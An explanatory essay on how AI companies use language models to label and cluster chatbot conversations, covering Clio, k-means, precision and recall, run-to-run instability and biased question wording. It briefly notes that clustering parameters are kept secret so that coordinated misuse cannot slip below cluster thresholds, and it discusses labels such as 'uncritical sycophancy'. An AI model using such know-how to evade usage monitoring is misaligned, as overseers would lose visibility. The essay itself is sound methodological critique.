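# How model-generated taxonomies shape what AI labs conclude about their own systems

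## Why AI companies use models to sort their users' conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots hold records of millions of conversations. Since about 2023 they have used language models to read and label those records and count the labels. They publish the counts in research papers, policy posts and data releases as evidence about what people do with chatbots and how the chatbots treat them.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that autumn, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), an article for the trade site PPC Land, so the estimate amounts to about a million people a week.

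To accept the 0.15%, a reader has to trust quite a few judgments:

- Someone decided what counts as an explicit indicator. OpenAI also gives a figure of 0.05% of messages, but that one covers "explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent", which is a wider definition. So the two numbers do not measure one thing in two units.
- An automated system applied the definition correctly, including to song lyrics, fiction, dark jokes and people who write about a friend.
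- The system's misses and false alarms roughly cancelled out, or somebody corrected for them.
- Users are the right thing to count. A single flagged conversation puts a person into the 0.15%, whatever else that person wrote that week.
- The weeks and accounts in the data resemble the rest.
- What people type is a decent guide to the state they are in.

OpenAI calls the figures its current best estimates and says they may change materially as it refines its definitions. It also warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. The estimate may well be about right, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether a slightly different definition would have produced 0.05% or 0.5%.

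### Why people do not read the logs

Companies could have people, rather than models, read conversations and write down what they find. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations with its chatbot Claude, gives four reasons why companies have found it hard to study usage data and share the results.

AI companies use models to sort conversations partly because users send millions of messages a day, far more than a human team could analyse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running their tool over 100,000 conversations at $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. Privacy is another reason, since people tell chatbots sensitive things about themselves and their employers. Reviewing conversations is also repetitive, and some of the content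 is distressing. Finally, usage data can show competitors who a company's customers are, so companies feel commercial pressure to keep it to themselves even where sharing it would benefit the public.

Only some of these reasons explain why companies use models instead of people. There are too many conversations for people to read them all, but they could read a random sample of a few thousand. Commercial secrecy makes publishing harder whether people or models do the reading. A model helps only because its output is a table of percentages, which a company can release without the logs, and the company still picks the percentages. Privacy is the main reason people don't read even a small sample, and companies have built their systems around it. OpenAI explains in the notes to its public usage data that classifiers sort the messages "without any human reading them". For *AI in the Enterprise*,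 a Microsoft study of its workplace assistant M365 Copilot, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked in an "eyes-off" environment. Only aggregate numbers could leave it, and only after a privacy review.

This protection makes it hard to notice when the model has misread a conversation, because people may not read the conversations themselves. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in August 2026, when it described a pilot in which outside researchers used its tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the study, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. A poorly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains that authorised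 enforcement staff can trace a suspicious group of conversations to the individual accounts behind it. Researchers who publish usage statistics cannot do this.

### Terms

The table gives the basic vocabulary. The rows on prevalence, precision and recall use the same invented example, a classifier that looks for talk of self-harm in 100,000 conversations.

| Term | Meaning | Example from chat logs |
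|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | A set of categories, often nested, for sorting conversations | "Writing", with "translation" and "fiction" beneath it |
| Facet | One question that a study asks of every conversation | "What task is the user working on?" |
| Cluster | A group of conversations with similar summaries; in open-ended clustering the group gets its name afterwards | Several hundred conversations that end up under "plan a trip on a small budget" |
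| Categorical classifier | A model that assigns each conversation to one or more categories defined in advance | OpenAI's work classifier should answer 1 to "rewrite this HR complaint" and 0 to "does ice reduce pimples?" |
| Judge model | The language model that reads a conversation and summarises, labels or scores it | GPT-4.1 mini, which labelled users' intents for Counts and colleagues |
| Prevalence | The true share of conversations that have a property | 30 of the 100,000 really concern self-harm: 0.03% |
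| Precision | The share of flagged conversations that really have the property | The classifier flags 50, and 20 of them are real: 40% |
| Recall | The share of conversations with the property that the classifier flags | It finds 20 of the 30: 67% |
| Reliability | The degree to which repeated or independent labelling gives the same answer | Two people, working separately, both label a message "tutoring" |
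| Construct validity | The degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after | Whether "learning" picks out people who are learning, or anyone who types "explain" |

In the invented example, the classifier flags 0.05% of conversations when the true share is 0.03%. A company that published the flagged share without correcting it would overstate the problem by two thirds. If the classifier had worse recall and better precision, the company would understate it.

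A judge model's labels can easily be reliable without having construct validity. If the model files every question about tax under "learning" every time it runs, its labels are consistent, but its count of people trying to learn may still be useless.

### What the labels are evidence for

Companies rest claims about usage, about model behaviour and about harm on labels of this sort, and the three need different amounts of support.

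Claims about usage tolerate classification errors best. Rijo examined the data that OpenAI released in October 2026, for which a model had sorted a million ChatGPT messages a month into 23 labels and seven broader topics. Writing fell from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. A mediocre classifier could still detect a drop of that size if it made the same kinds of errors in both years. The meaning of the categories is less certain. Work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period, but the classifier is instructed to judge only whether the user's last message seems likely to be part of some work or employment, given the messages before it. That judgment is often a guess about circumstances nobody mentioned. OpenAI advises readers to treat such labels as inferred categories, not as users' reports about themselves.

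Claims about a model's behaviour also need a standard for what the model should have done. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of responses that fell short of desired behaviour by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI defines desired behaviour in its own taxonomies, which it also uses to teach the model how to respond. Outside clinicians who rated responses found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52% over the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is somewhat unclear even among professionals.

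Claims about harm need the strongest evidence, mainly because the harms are rare and even a low error rate can badly distort a small percentage. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every thousand messages that lack the property it looks for. If the property is "writing", at 21.4% of messages, these errors add less than a tenth of a percentage point, which hardly matters. If the property is suicidal ideation, at 0.05% of messages, they add about a tenth of a point and triple the published figure. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Misses lower the figure, and they are harder to find because no one has a list of them.

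Small samples make this worse. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. Even if every conversation in the sample was from the US, 0.002% would be only about five conversations, so misclassifying one would change the rate by a fifth. A misuse rate from a quiet week is also a poor guide to a busy one. By Election Day, the share of US conversations about elections or voting had passed 5%, roughly ten times the earlier figure, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

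People also rely more heavily on harm figures than on usage figures. If the share of conversations classified as writing is off by two percentage points, an economist's chart is slightly wrong. But a company that cites a low misuse rate as evidence that its safeguards work should be able to show precision and recall measured on real traffic.

### Where the method came from

Two decades ago, researchers faced a simpler version of the problem with search engines. To learn why people searched, they went through query logs by hand and drew up short lists of intents, such as reaching a particular website, finding information or completing a transaction. Those lists fit chatbots less well, since people also ask a chatbot to write things or just to talk.

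Shah, White and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to create a taxonomy of user intents (*Using Large Language Models to Generate, Validate, and Apply User Intent Taxonomies*, 2023). They gave it 1,000 conversations from Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and asked for four to six categories with descriptions and examples. GPT-4 produced three slightly different versions, which two of the researchers merged into one taxonomy with five categories: information retrieval, problem solving, learning, content creation and leisure.

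Two people then tried to use the resulting categories and agreed on three conversations out of ten. Much of their disagreement was over whether to label a conversation information retrieval or learning. Given a question like "Does the state of Washington have income tax?", one annotator would often choose learning, assuming the user was collecting facts for some larger purpose. That may be true, but it can't be determined from the log. Disagreement fell to 20% after more discussion and after GPT-4 supplied examples of what did not belong in each category.

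Shah and colleagues involved people in the process because they saw two dangers in having a language model both write a taxonomy and apply it. Nobody outside the model has validated the categories, and there may be "an undesirable feedback loop". For example, a model that treats most factual questions as attempts to learn will write a broad learning category and then label many conversations as learning. If it misses some kind of conversation when writing the taxonomy, it will later put those conversations in whichever category seems closest. Hardly any end up in "other", so the taxonomy seems complete. The internal checks all come out well, because the same reading of the data produced both the categories and the labels.

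In the same paper, humans had a smaller role in a second study, which compared Bing Chat with ordinary search. GPT-4 wrote a new taxonomy from 1,000 requests, confirmed that all 1,000 fitted it, and then labelled 16,987 more without ever choosing "other". The researchers checked 100 labels by hand and accepted 95, but they judged each label against GPT-4's own definition, so the check could not show whether the boundaries between categories made sense.

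Some evidence suggests that the loop does less damage than one might fear. Shah and colleagues ran their prompt ten times on each of three models, GPT-4 and the open models Mistral and Hermes, using a different random portion of the data each time. Each of the five original categories appeared in at least 25 of the 30 runs, so they are probably not a quirk of GPT-4. The strength of this evidence depends on how independent the runs were. The researchers had already refined the prompt while working on GPT-4's first taxonomy, every run produced exactly five categories, and language models learn from much the same text.

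Microsoft's TnT-LLM, one of two systems that followed in 2024, generates a taxonomy from a body of text. Counts and colleagues later ran it on WildChat, a public dataset of real ChatGPT conversations, and merged the output with categories from Microsoft's product managers. The managers' categories added human judgment from outside the model. But part of the resulting scheme for classifying office work comes from conversations with another company's chatbot, and Anthropic found that WildChat leans toward casual and creative use.

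In December of that year, Anthropic's Clio did away with fixed categories. It groups summaries of conversations by similarity, then names the groups. Anthropic described the steps as "powered entirely by Claude, not by human analysts", so Claude summarises, groups and names conversations that it took part in. Anthropic did test the tool on artificial transcripts whose topics the company already knew, which is a form of outside check, though not on real traffic.

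In 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all publish studies of this kind. OpenAI regularly updates the charts in *Signals individual data* (2026), which cover personal ChatGPT accounts but not business ones. Microsoft reports on its workplace assistant and has covered the consumer version of Copilot in *It's About Time*. Anthropic publishes analyses of Claude and, in its spring 2026 pilot, let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR use the data to study their own questions.

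## How open-ended clustering turns conversations into categories

Clio creates its categories in a series of steps, most of which Claude carries out. Each step works on the output of the previous one, so the category that a user's words count towards depends on many small choices made along the way.

### One conversation, step by step

Tamkin and colleagues show each step from conversation to category for a few WildChat conversations. In one, the user wrote "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The user was giving a language model extra training (finetuning), and the job was using too much of the graphics processor (GPU).

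Clio starts with a facet question, in this case "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude 3 Haiku, a small, inexpensive model, answers it for every conversation. It must write in English, use at most two sentences and leave out all proper nouns. The researchers supply the first words of each answer, so every summary begins the same way. For the GPU question, the model wrote that the user wanted code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption while fine-tuning a large language model. This summary is fair, but it omits the function the user was calling and mentions a request for code that the user never made.

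A much smaller model then converts each summary into 768 numbers, called an embedding. Each embedding is a point in space, and summaries with similar meanings get nearby points. An algorithm called k-means divides the points into groups. For each group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside, then must write a name that distinguishes the group from its neighbours.

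A large run can produce thousands of groups, too many to read, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 groups at a time and suggests broader categories for them. It removes duplicate categories, assigns each group to one of those that remain, and renames each category to fit the groups assigned to it. Then the process repeats one level up. The number of categories shrinks by about the same factor at each level. With 1,000 groups at the bottom, ten categories at the top and three levels, the factor is $(10/1000)^{1/2}$, or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100.

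The GPU question travelled through the levels like this:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| User's message | "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm" |
| Summary | The user wants code or guidance on using less GPU capacity when fine-tuning a large language model |
| Base cluster | "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation" |
| Intermediate cluster | "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models" |
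| Top-level cluster | "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" |

The first two cluster names are good, but the top-level name is almost meaningless. Another WildChat user's request for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" landed in the same top-level category. It's hard to see what anyone would learn from the percentage of conversations in a category that includes both that request and the GPU question. Someone who added up the top-level categories with "coding" or "software" in their names would also miss the GPU question, which most people would call a programming problem.

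Claude doesn't detect this when it builds the upper levels, because it works from cluster names and descriptions without rereading the conversations. It is also instructed to choose one parent for each cluster, even where several would fit.

Before an analyst sees the results, Clio discards every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and Claude removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. The size rule protects privacy, but it also limits what researchers can find. Anthropic doesn't publish the minimum, but if it were fifty people, for example, the published data would not show a cluster of forty people doing something unusual. Anthropic's enforcement staff run Clio without the size rule, so they can see small clusters that researchers can't.

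### Where k-means draws the lines

K-means tries to make the groups as tight as possible. Formally, it looks for the division into $k$ clusters that minimises

$$J = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $C_j$ is one of the clusters, $x$ is the position of a summary in it, and $\mu_j$ is the cluster's centre, meaning the average position of its members. So $J$ is the squared distance from each point to its own centre, added up over all the points. The usual procedure begins with $k$ centres in more or less random places. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

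Somebody has to choose $k$ for the algorithm, because more clusters allow a smaller $J$, which reaches zero when every conversation has its own cluster. At Anthropic, the people who run Clio set $k$ according to dataset size. They keep the exact values secret because a spammer who knew them could work out how much coordinated activity would fit without forming its own cluster. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025) start with more clusters than they expect to need, then have a language model merge similar pairs until it rejects all the remaining candidates. This removes the fixed $k$, but the number of categories now depends on how readily the model merges clusters.

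A small invented example shows how much one boundary can matter. Suppose 100 summaries sit on a line, with 40 requests to fix code at position 0, 20 requests to explain code at 4, and 40 requests for coursework help at 10. With $k=2$, the middle group must join either the left or the right group. If it joins the left, that cluster's centre is at 1.33 and $J$ is 213. If it joins the right, that cluster's centre is at 8 and $J$ is 480. Joining the left gives the lower $J$, so the split is 60/40.

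If the researcher rewords the facet question slightly and the middle group's summaries change from "explain what this code does" to "understand how a function works", the group moves to position 6 and the results reverse.

| Position of the middle group | $J$ if it joins the left | $J$ if it joins the right | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 213 | 480 | 60/40 |
| 5 | 333 | 333 | Either, depending on the starting centres |
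| 6 | 480 | 213 | 40/60 |

Users behaved the same way in every row, but someone writing a report would conclude from the first row that most people come for help with programming, and from the last that most come to learn. The cluster names would probably change too, since Claude bases each name on the conversations in the cluster.

In the row for position 5, both groupings are equally tight and each is stable once the algorithm reaches it, so the result depends on where the centres started. Either grouping is stable anywhere between 4 and 6. Analysts can run k-means many times and keep the result with the lowest $J$, which would decide between the groupings at 4.5 but not at 5.

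A real run has thousands of clusters, so moving one to a different category will rarely reverse a main finding. The risk is greatest when many similar conversations could fit either of two categories that people care about. Requests to explain code are a plausible example, since they could count as work or education.

### Conversations don't come in natural groups

The example suited k-means because it had gaps between the groups, which real conversations mostly lack. Tamkin and colleagues write that k-means works surprisingly well for finding neighbourhoods in what is really "a continuous manifold of conversation types". This means that requests vary smoothly between fixing code and studying programming, with people at every point along the range. K-means still returns as many clusters as the user specifies. Given 100 points spread evenly along a line and $k=2$, it splits them in the middle,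 and a model can then write a sensible name for each half.

So the clusters were not in the data all along. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) use models to list the ways AI agents fail. They avoid the word "infer" because it would suggest a "hidden ground-truth taxonomy waiting to be recovered", and they think there isn't one.

This doesn't make the categories arbitrary. A city can be divided into neighbourhoods in several reasonable ways, and a map using any of them can still be useful for getting around. Comparisons of category size are less reliable, because they depend on where the boundaries are drawn.

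Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises the company's outside partners that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings. A topic can split across several clusters if Claude describes the same behaviour in different ways, and a single cluster can combine several small topics. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to meet the privacy minimum, so some published clusters combine distinct activities. The company plans to raise the minimum substantially in future studies, which will presumably mean more merging or more gaps.

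A reader therefore can't take the size of one cluster as the share of conversations on that topic, because other clusters may cover the same subject under different names. The upper levels of the hierarchy partly correct for this by combining many base clusters. Tamkin and colleagues, for example, add up many base clusters when they report that "Web and mobile application development" made up over 10% of a million Claude conversations. The figure still depends on which clusters Claude assigned to that category and which it assigned to a neighboring one.

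Clio also puts each conversation in exactly one cluster. As of May 2026, Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics. If someone asks for a wedding speech and then asks about a rash, Clio will probably count only one of the two requests. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries by hand, the main fault they found was that summaries of long conversations left out some topics. They also found that the model usually kept the more harmful requests if there were any.

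The 10% of conversations with more than one topic may not matter much for big topics, but they can for small ones. Anthropic's partners at Stanford and Oxford each had a sample of about 250,000 conversations, of which about 25,000 would have had more than one topic. A health topic with a cluster of 2,500 conversations would appear to make up 1% of such a sample. If it was also the lost second topic in one in twenty of the mixed conversations, that would add another 1,250, and its true share would be 1.5%. Topics that people tend to raise in passing will be undercounted the most.

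### Asking a model to write the list

Microsoft's TnT-LLM creates categories more directly. A language model drafts a list of categories from one batch of texts, revises it as it reads further batches, and reviews the full list at the end. The model then uses the finished list to label a sample of the data. This labeled sample is used to train small classifiers that can label the rest with little compute.

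Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, applied the method to transcripts from Ash, a therapy chatbot, to find out which therapeutic techniques it used. Several of them work or have worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They first ran k-means on summaries of the conversations, but five of the eight clusters were barely distinguishable mixtures of greeting, reflecting and asking. So they had a model extract 37,453 short descriptions of individual therapeutic moves from 606 conversations, and used k-means only to make sure that each batch of descriptions was varied. The model drafted 13 categories from these descriptions and still had 13 after 15 rounds of revision. The researchers merged two of them, which left ten techniques, a category for greetings and logistics, and "none of the above".

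The result is a set of written definitions. The definition of grounding and emotion regulation, for example, includes breathing exercises and attention to the senses but excludes ordinary summaries. A clinician can read that definition and object to it, but nobody can object in the same way to a k-means boundary, because it is only a set of points equidistant from two cluster centres in 768 dimensions.

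Written categories also allow several labels at once, which Hull and colleagues needed. They labelled excerpts containing six of the chatbot's turns. For nine of the eleven categories they tested, more than 99.9% of the excerpts with that label also had at least one other. Allowing only one label per excerpt would have lost most of what they found. Techniques in a therapy session probably overlap more than topics on Claude.ai do, but researchers also use Anthropic's tool to study how Claude behaves, where the comparison seems closer.

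The list may depend on the order in which the model reads the data. Soroka and colleagues say that when models make up labels for a dataset, shuffling the data changes the results. Every round began from the previous round's list, so the steady count of 13 doesn't show that a fresh start would have led to the same 13.

Labelling is much more consistent when the model applies a finished list of categories. When Hull and colleagues reran their labelling model on the same 660 excerpts, it repeated 97.2% of its 7,260 yes-or-no decisions.

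### How much the categories change between runs

Two Clio runs on the same conversations can diverge at several points:

- Claude writes the summaries with a little randomness in its choice of words.
- K-means normally begins from random centres.
- Claude names each cluster from a random sample of its summaries, with a good deal more randomness in the wording.
- It builds the hierarchy with the same setting, and sees the candidate categories in shuffled order.

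Converting a summary into an embedding adds almost no variation between runs, since the same text gives practically the same numbers every time. But Tamkin and colleagues planned to move Clio to newer Claude models as they appeared, so two studies a year apart may also differ in which model summarised the conversations and named the clusters.

Anthropic gives no figure for how far two runs differ. Other researchers have measured it for similar methods, mostly on material other than chatbot logs. Many of them use the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings of the same items. Take every possible pair of items. The two groupings agree on a pair if both put the two items together or both keep them apart. The index is the share of pairs on which they agree, corrected for luck:

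$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, the 100 summaries form 4,950 pairs, and the 60/40 and 40/60 splits differ on 1,600 of them, which are all the pairs of one middle summary and one from either end. The splits therefore agree on 68% of pairs, while two random groupings of these sizes would agree on about 50%. This gives an index of 0.35, even though only a fifth of the summaries changed sides.

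With many clusters, the same amount of movement lowers the index less. If the clusters are similar in size and the items that move scatter widely, the index is roughly the square of the share of items that stay in the same cluster.

*TriTopic* (2026), which proposes a new way of finding topics in documents, reports an index of about 0.72 between runs of standard methods. By the rough rule above, around 15% of the items would have changed groups. Because the paper is promoting a rival method, its figure may understate how consistent the standard ones are. *AgentGrad* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, reports lower scores for a language model that clustered written notes on how to fix particular failures. Five runs on the same notes gave an index of 0.515 for one benchmark and 0.412 for another, which would mean that roughly 30% to 35% of the notes changed groups. *AgentGrad*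 considers these scores good because they are well above chance. That's reasonable for judging whether the notes have any structure, but scores this low give little support for publishing the size of each group.

Themes seem to be more stable across runs than their exact membership. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes a taxonomy of how other models reason. Five runs produced a total of 93 features, which fell into 17 groups of similar meaning. Most groups contained features from at least four of the runs, and only one came from a single run. Shah and colleagues had found much the same for their five user intents. So a reader can be fairly confident that a theme found by clustering is really there. Neither result shows whether each theme would contain the same number of conversations in another run.

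There is less evidence on what happens when a different model does the grouping. In *TRACE*, Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) had two language models sort the same 56 activities of software teams into families. The totals were close, at eight and nine families, but the models could still have grouped the activities differently.

The most detailed test of repeatability is by Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*. They gave eight leading models 100 pieces of customer feedback and asked for the main themes, with ten runs for each of three questions. They then measured "theme churn". If two runs return $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, and $M$ of these match, churn is

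$$1 - \frac{2M}{K_1 + K_2}$$

Two lists of five themes that share three have a churn of 0.4. Among the models that reliably gave usable answers, Claude Fable 5 was the steadiest, with a churn of 0.616, roughly what two lists of five would have if they shared only two themes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the least steady, at 0.877.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a tool like Clio. The models read all the feedback at once and named only a handful of top themes, so a theme that slipped from fifth place to sixth counted as gone. Some of the churn is also just the same theme under two names, and the measured rate depends heavily on the rule for matching themes. Bagal and colleagues counted two themes as the same if the embeddings of their names had a similarity of at least 0.82. In a second set of runs with Fable 5, churn was 0.552 under that rule, but 0.357 with a threshold of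 0.76 and 0.812 with a threshold of 0.90.

Better prompts did not solve it. Bagal and colleagues tried three, one of which told the model to use standard labels and stable boundaries, and none came close to what they achieved by fixing the categories in advance. For that comparison they used Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 pieces of feedback throughout:

| Method | Theme churn | Average difference in counts for matching themes |
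|---|---|---|
| The model reads everything at once | 0.765 | 24% |
| Ten batches, then one call to combine them | 0.841 | 25% |
| An agent looks up stored categories and labels | 0.104 | 0% |

The last row is less impressive than it seems, since the agent was reading existing labels. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the stored taxonomy could make the results unstable again. But a company that keeps one taxonomy for several years can at least compare one year with the next, which it can't safely do if it clusters from scratch each time.

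Relying less on language models also seems to make taxonomies more stable. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared methods for classifying software engineering problems over five runs each. The method that relied on embeddings and made fewer model calls produced the more stable structure. Clio builds its base clusters from embeddings but relies heavily on Claude for the upper levels. The broad categories that get the most attention may therefore be less repeatable than the small clusters beneath them, though no one seems to have tested this.

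Anthropic could fairly easily measure how much Clio's categories vary between runs by running it ten times on one sample and publishing the range for each category. A single score for the whole clustering would be less helpful, because some clusters are surely much more stable than others. *ERICA* (2026) defines an index for individual clusters, based on how consistently the same items return to the same cluster over many trials. The index is 1 for a cluster that never changes, and falls to one divided by the number of clusters if items are assigned at random.

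Even a perfect consistency score would not make a category correct. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested an older topic-finding method on artificial texts whose true topics were known, and found that consistency did not guarantee accuracy. Anthropic now recommends using categorical classifiers to measure how common something is, then open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

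## How the wording of questions and labels tilts the findings

Clusters and classifiers both start from a question that a researcher writes, and a bad question can produce neat categories for something that isn't in the conversations. Anthropic warns its research partners about this with a deliberately absurd example, a facet called the "user's expected attitude toward running". Almost nobody mentions running to a chatbot, but Claude would still give an answer for every conversation. It might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sitting still and so dislikes running. K-means would then group the answers, and the researcher would receive a breakdown of Claude users' attitudes toward running.

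A question like "what did the assistant do wrong?" is more likely to mislead researchers than one that produces an obviously implausible breakdown, because its answers sound plausible. According to Anthropic, if a researcher asks for a critique of a conversation in which Claude behaved well, Claude "will find a critique and state it plainly, no matter how small".

### Questions that allow no "none"

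Suppose a researcher studies 1,000 conversations, 20 of which contain a real problem. In the first row of this example, the question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation. In the other two rows, Claude may answer "nothing notable". It then misses two of the real problems and still names a problem in some of the 980 ordinary conversations.

| Question | Real problems named | Ordinary conversations given a problem | Apparent problem rate | Share of named problems that are real |
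|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "none" option | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% |
| "None" option, 10% of ordinary conversations still labelled | 18 | 98 | 11.6% | 16% |
| "None" option, 1% of ordinary conversations still labelled | 18 | 10 | 2.8% | 64% |

In the first row, the ordinary conversations also determine which problems look most common, so a forced question can exaggerate small faults and hide serious ones in the same run. If Claude usually complains that a good answer lacked a caveat, "overconfidence" will rank first whatever happened in the 20 bad conversations. Those 20 may not form their own cluster. If they were spread evenly over five clusters of 200, each would contain only four of them, too few for anyone to notice.

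Anthropic recommends giving Claude an explicit "nothing notable" or "n/a" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering. The table shows that the "n/a" option works only if the judge model uses it properly. In the middle row, the apparent rate is still almost six times the true rate.

Tests on other tasks suggest that models often fail to reject all the options when none is valid. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice questions, warned the models that there might be no valid option, and penalised invalid choices. The models still chose a wrong answer in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. Even on questions they had reliably answered in their original form, GPT-5 did so 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*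 (2026) offered "none of the above" on selection problems. No model chose it when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and a Claude 4.5 model only 3%.

An extra option can also attract too many answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a newly added "Unknown" option on 42% of the problems in one logic test. Without that option, it had answered 78% of them correctly. But on four other tests, it chose "Unknown" less than 4% of the time. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which measured social bias, a neutral option rarely moved the results by more than five percentage points.

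None of these experiments involved sorting chat logs, and their results conflict too much for a researcher to assume that a "none" option will work for a particular question. The researcher would need to test it on conversations that people can read.

### A study that used both remedies

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the Stanford study from Anthropic's pilot, gives the exact wording of its questions, so readers can see where the remedies helped.

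One of Shao and colleagues' main findings is that 49.7% of conversations contain friction. That figure comes from a yes-or-no question about "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", which also counts unmet expectations and clarification loops. The researchers acknowledge that this definition is broad. A user who asks a vague question and then adds a detail could plausibly count, though many readers would not call that friction.

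When a conversation passed this filter, the researchers asked Claude to describe what went wrong and started its answer with "The friction occurs when". Claude could in theory reply "No friction detected", but that doesn't make sense after those words. This second question was therefore unlikely to catch many of the filter's mistakes.

A similar pair of questions about learning worked better. About 175,000 conversations passed a filter for users trying to learn something. Claude then had to choose one of six teaching methods or "not applicable" for each conversation, and it chose "not applicable" for about a third. That option removed many conversations that the filter had let through, though the two answers don't strictly conflict, since a person can try to learn without being taught.

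The "Not applicable" label also changes the denominator of a percentage. Shao and colleagues report that 56% of conversations with a task they could assess were at least "consequential", meaning that the task affected other people, was hard to undo or carried high stakes. But 34% of all conversations had no such task, so the share of all conversations with consequential work is about 37%. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it was over half of Claude conversations. The 67% figure for conversations in which Claude teaches similarly excludes those that failed the learning filter. The share across all conversations is about 47%.

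The politeness question had no "not applicable" option, so Claude had to label each user rude, blunt, neutral, polite or deferential. It chose blunt 81.5% of the time. The definition of "blunt" covers bare requests with no softening language, while "neutral" covers a matter-of-fact tone without the usual politeness markers. Someone who types "convert this to a table" fits both, so a small edit to either definition might have made neutral the most common label. The two categories' combined share, 93% of conversations, is probably a safer finding than the share for blunt alone.

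The question about users' attitudes to AI and work is the most similar to the running example. Its filter included anyone likely to be discussing or asking about technology's effect on jobs or careers. Claude then rated each person's optimism from 1 to 5, using their statements, opinions or tone, and put 63% in the top two levels. People who only wanted career advice also received a rating, though they may have expressed no view.

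More reassuringly, two ways of having Claude judge whether tasks were high-stakes gave similar totals. The classification into levels gave about 8% of all conversations, and a separate yes-or-no question gave 7.8%. Both prompts used the same concrete examples, such as regulatory filings and contracts with legal liability. The two methods could have picked different conversations, but the format of a question seems to matter less when its definition is specific.

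### Why category names sound worse than the conversations

Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Legal guidance can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", a correct answer without hedging can be labeled "overconfidence", and Claude simply agreeing with a user can be labeled "uncritical sycophancy".

Anthropic's own instructions cause part of this tilt. The prompts that Tamkin and colleagues published tell Claude that "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred" when it proposes broad categories and when it merges duplicates. The prompt for naming the small base clusters has no such preference, though it tells Claude not to hesitate to identify harmful topics. The tilt may therefore be strongest in the broad categories, which most readers look at first. Both kinds of prompt also tell Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith.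 Anthropic says Claude adds to the tilt because it tends to name an issue when asked to describe harms.

Suppose a cluster contains 500 conversations in which Claude agreed with the user's plan. The plan was fine in 460 of them, and Claude should have objected in the other 40. The summary "the assistant endorsed the plan without raising concerns" is accurate for all 500. Claude then has to name the cluster in at most ten words that distinguish it from its neighbours. "Agreement with users' plans" is accurate but might also fit the neighbours. "Uncritical sycophancy" is more distinctive and seems to fit every summary, but it fairly describes only 8% of the conversations. When Claude groups clusters at the next level up, it may rely on that name and put this cluster with much worse ones.

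The published accuracy figures don't show how often this happens. When Anthropic checked topic clusters by hand for the 2024 paper, about 3% of conversations were not clearly described by their cluster. Anthropic did not validate facets that judge Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and it tells readers not to cite the accuracy figures in support of them. Friction is at least partly a judgement about Claude's behaviour. The Oxford group studied how users feel and how Claude behaves, and nobody had validated questions of that kind.

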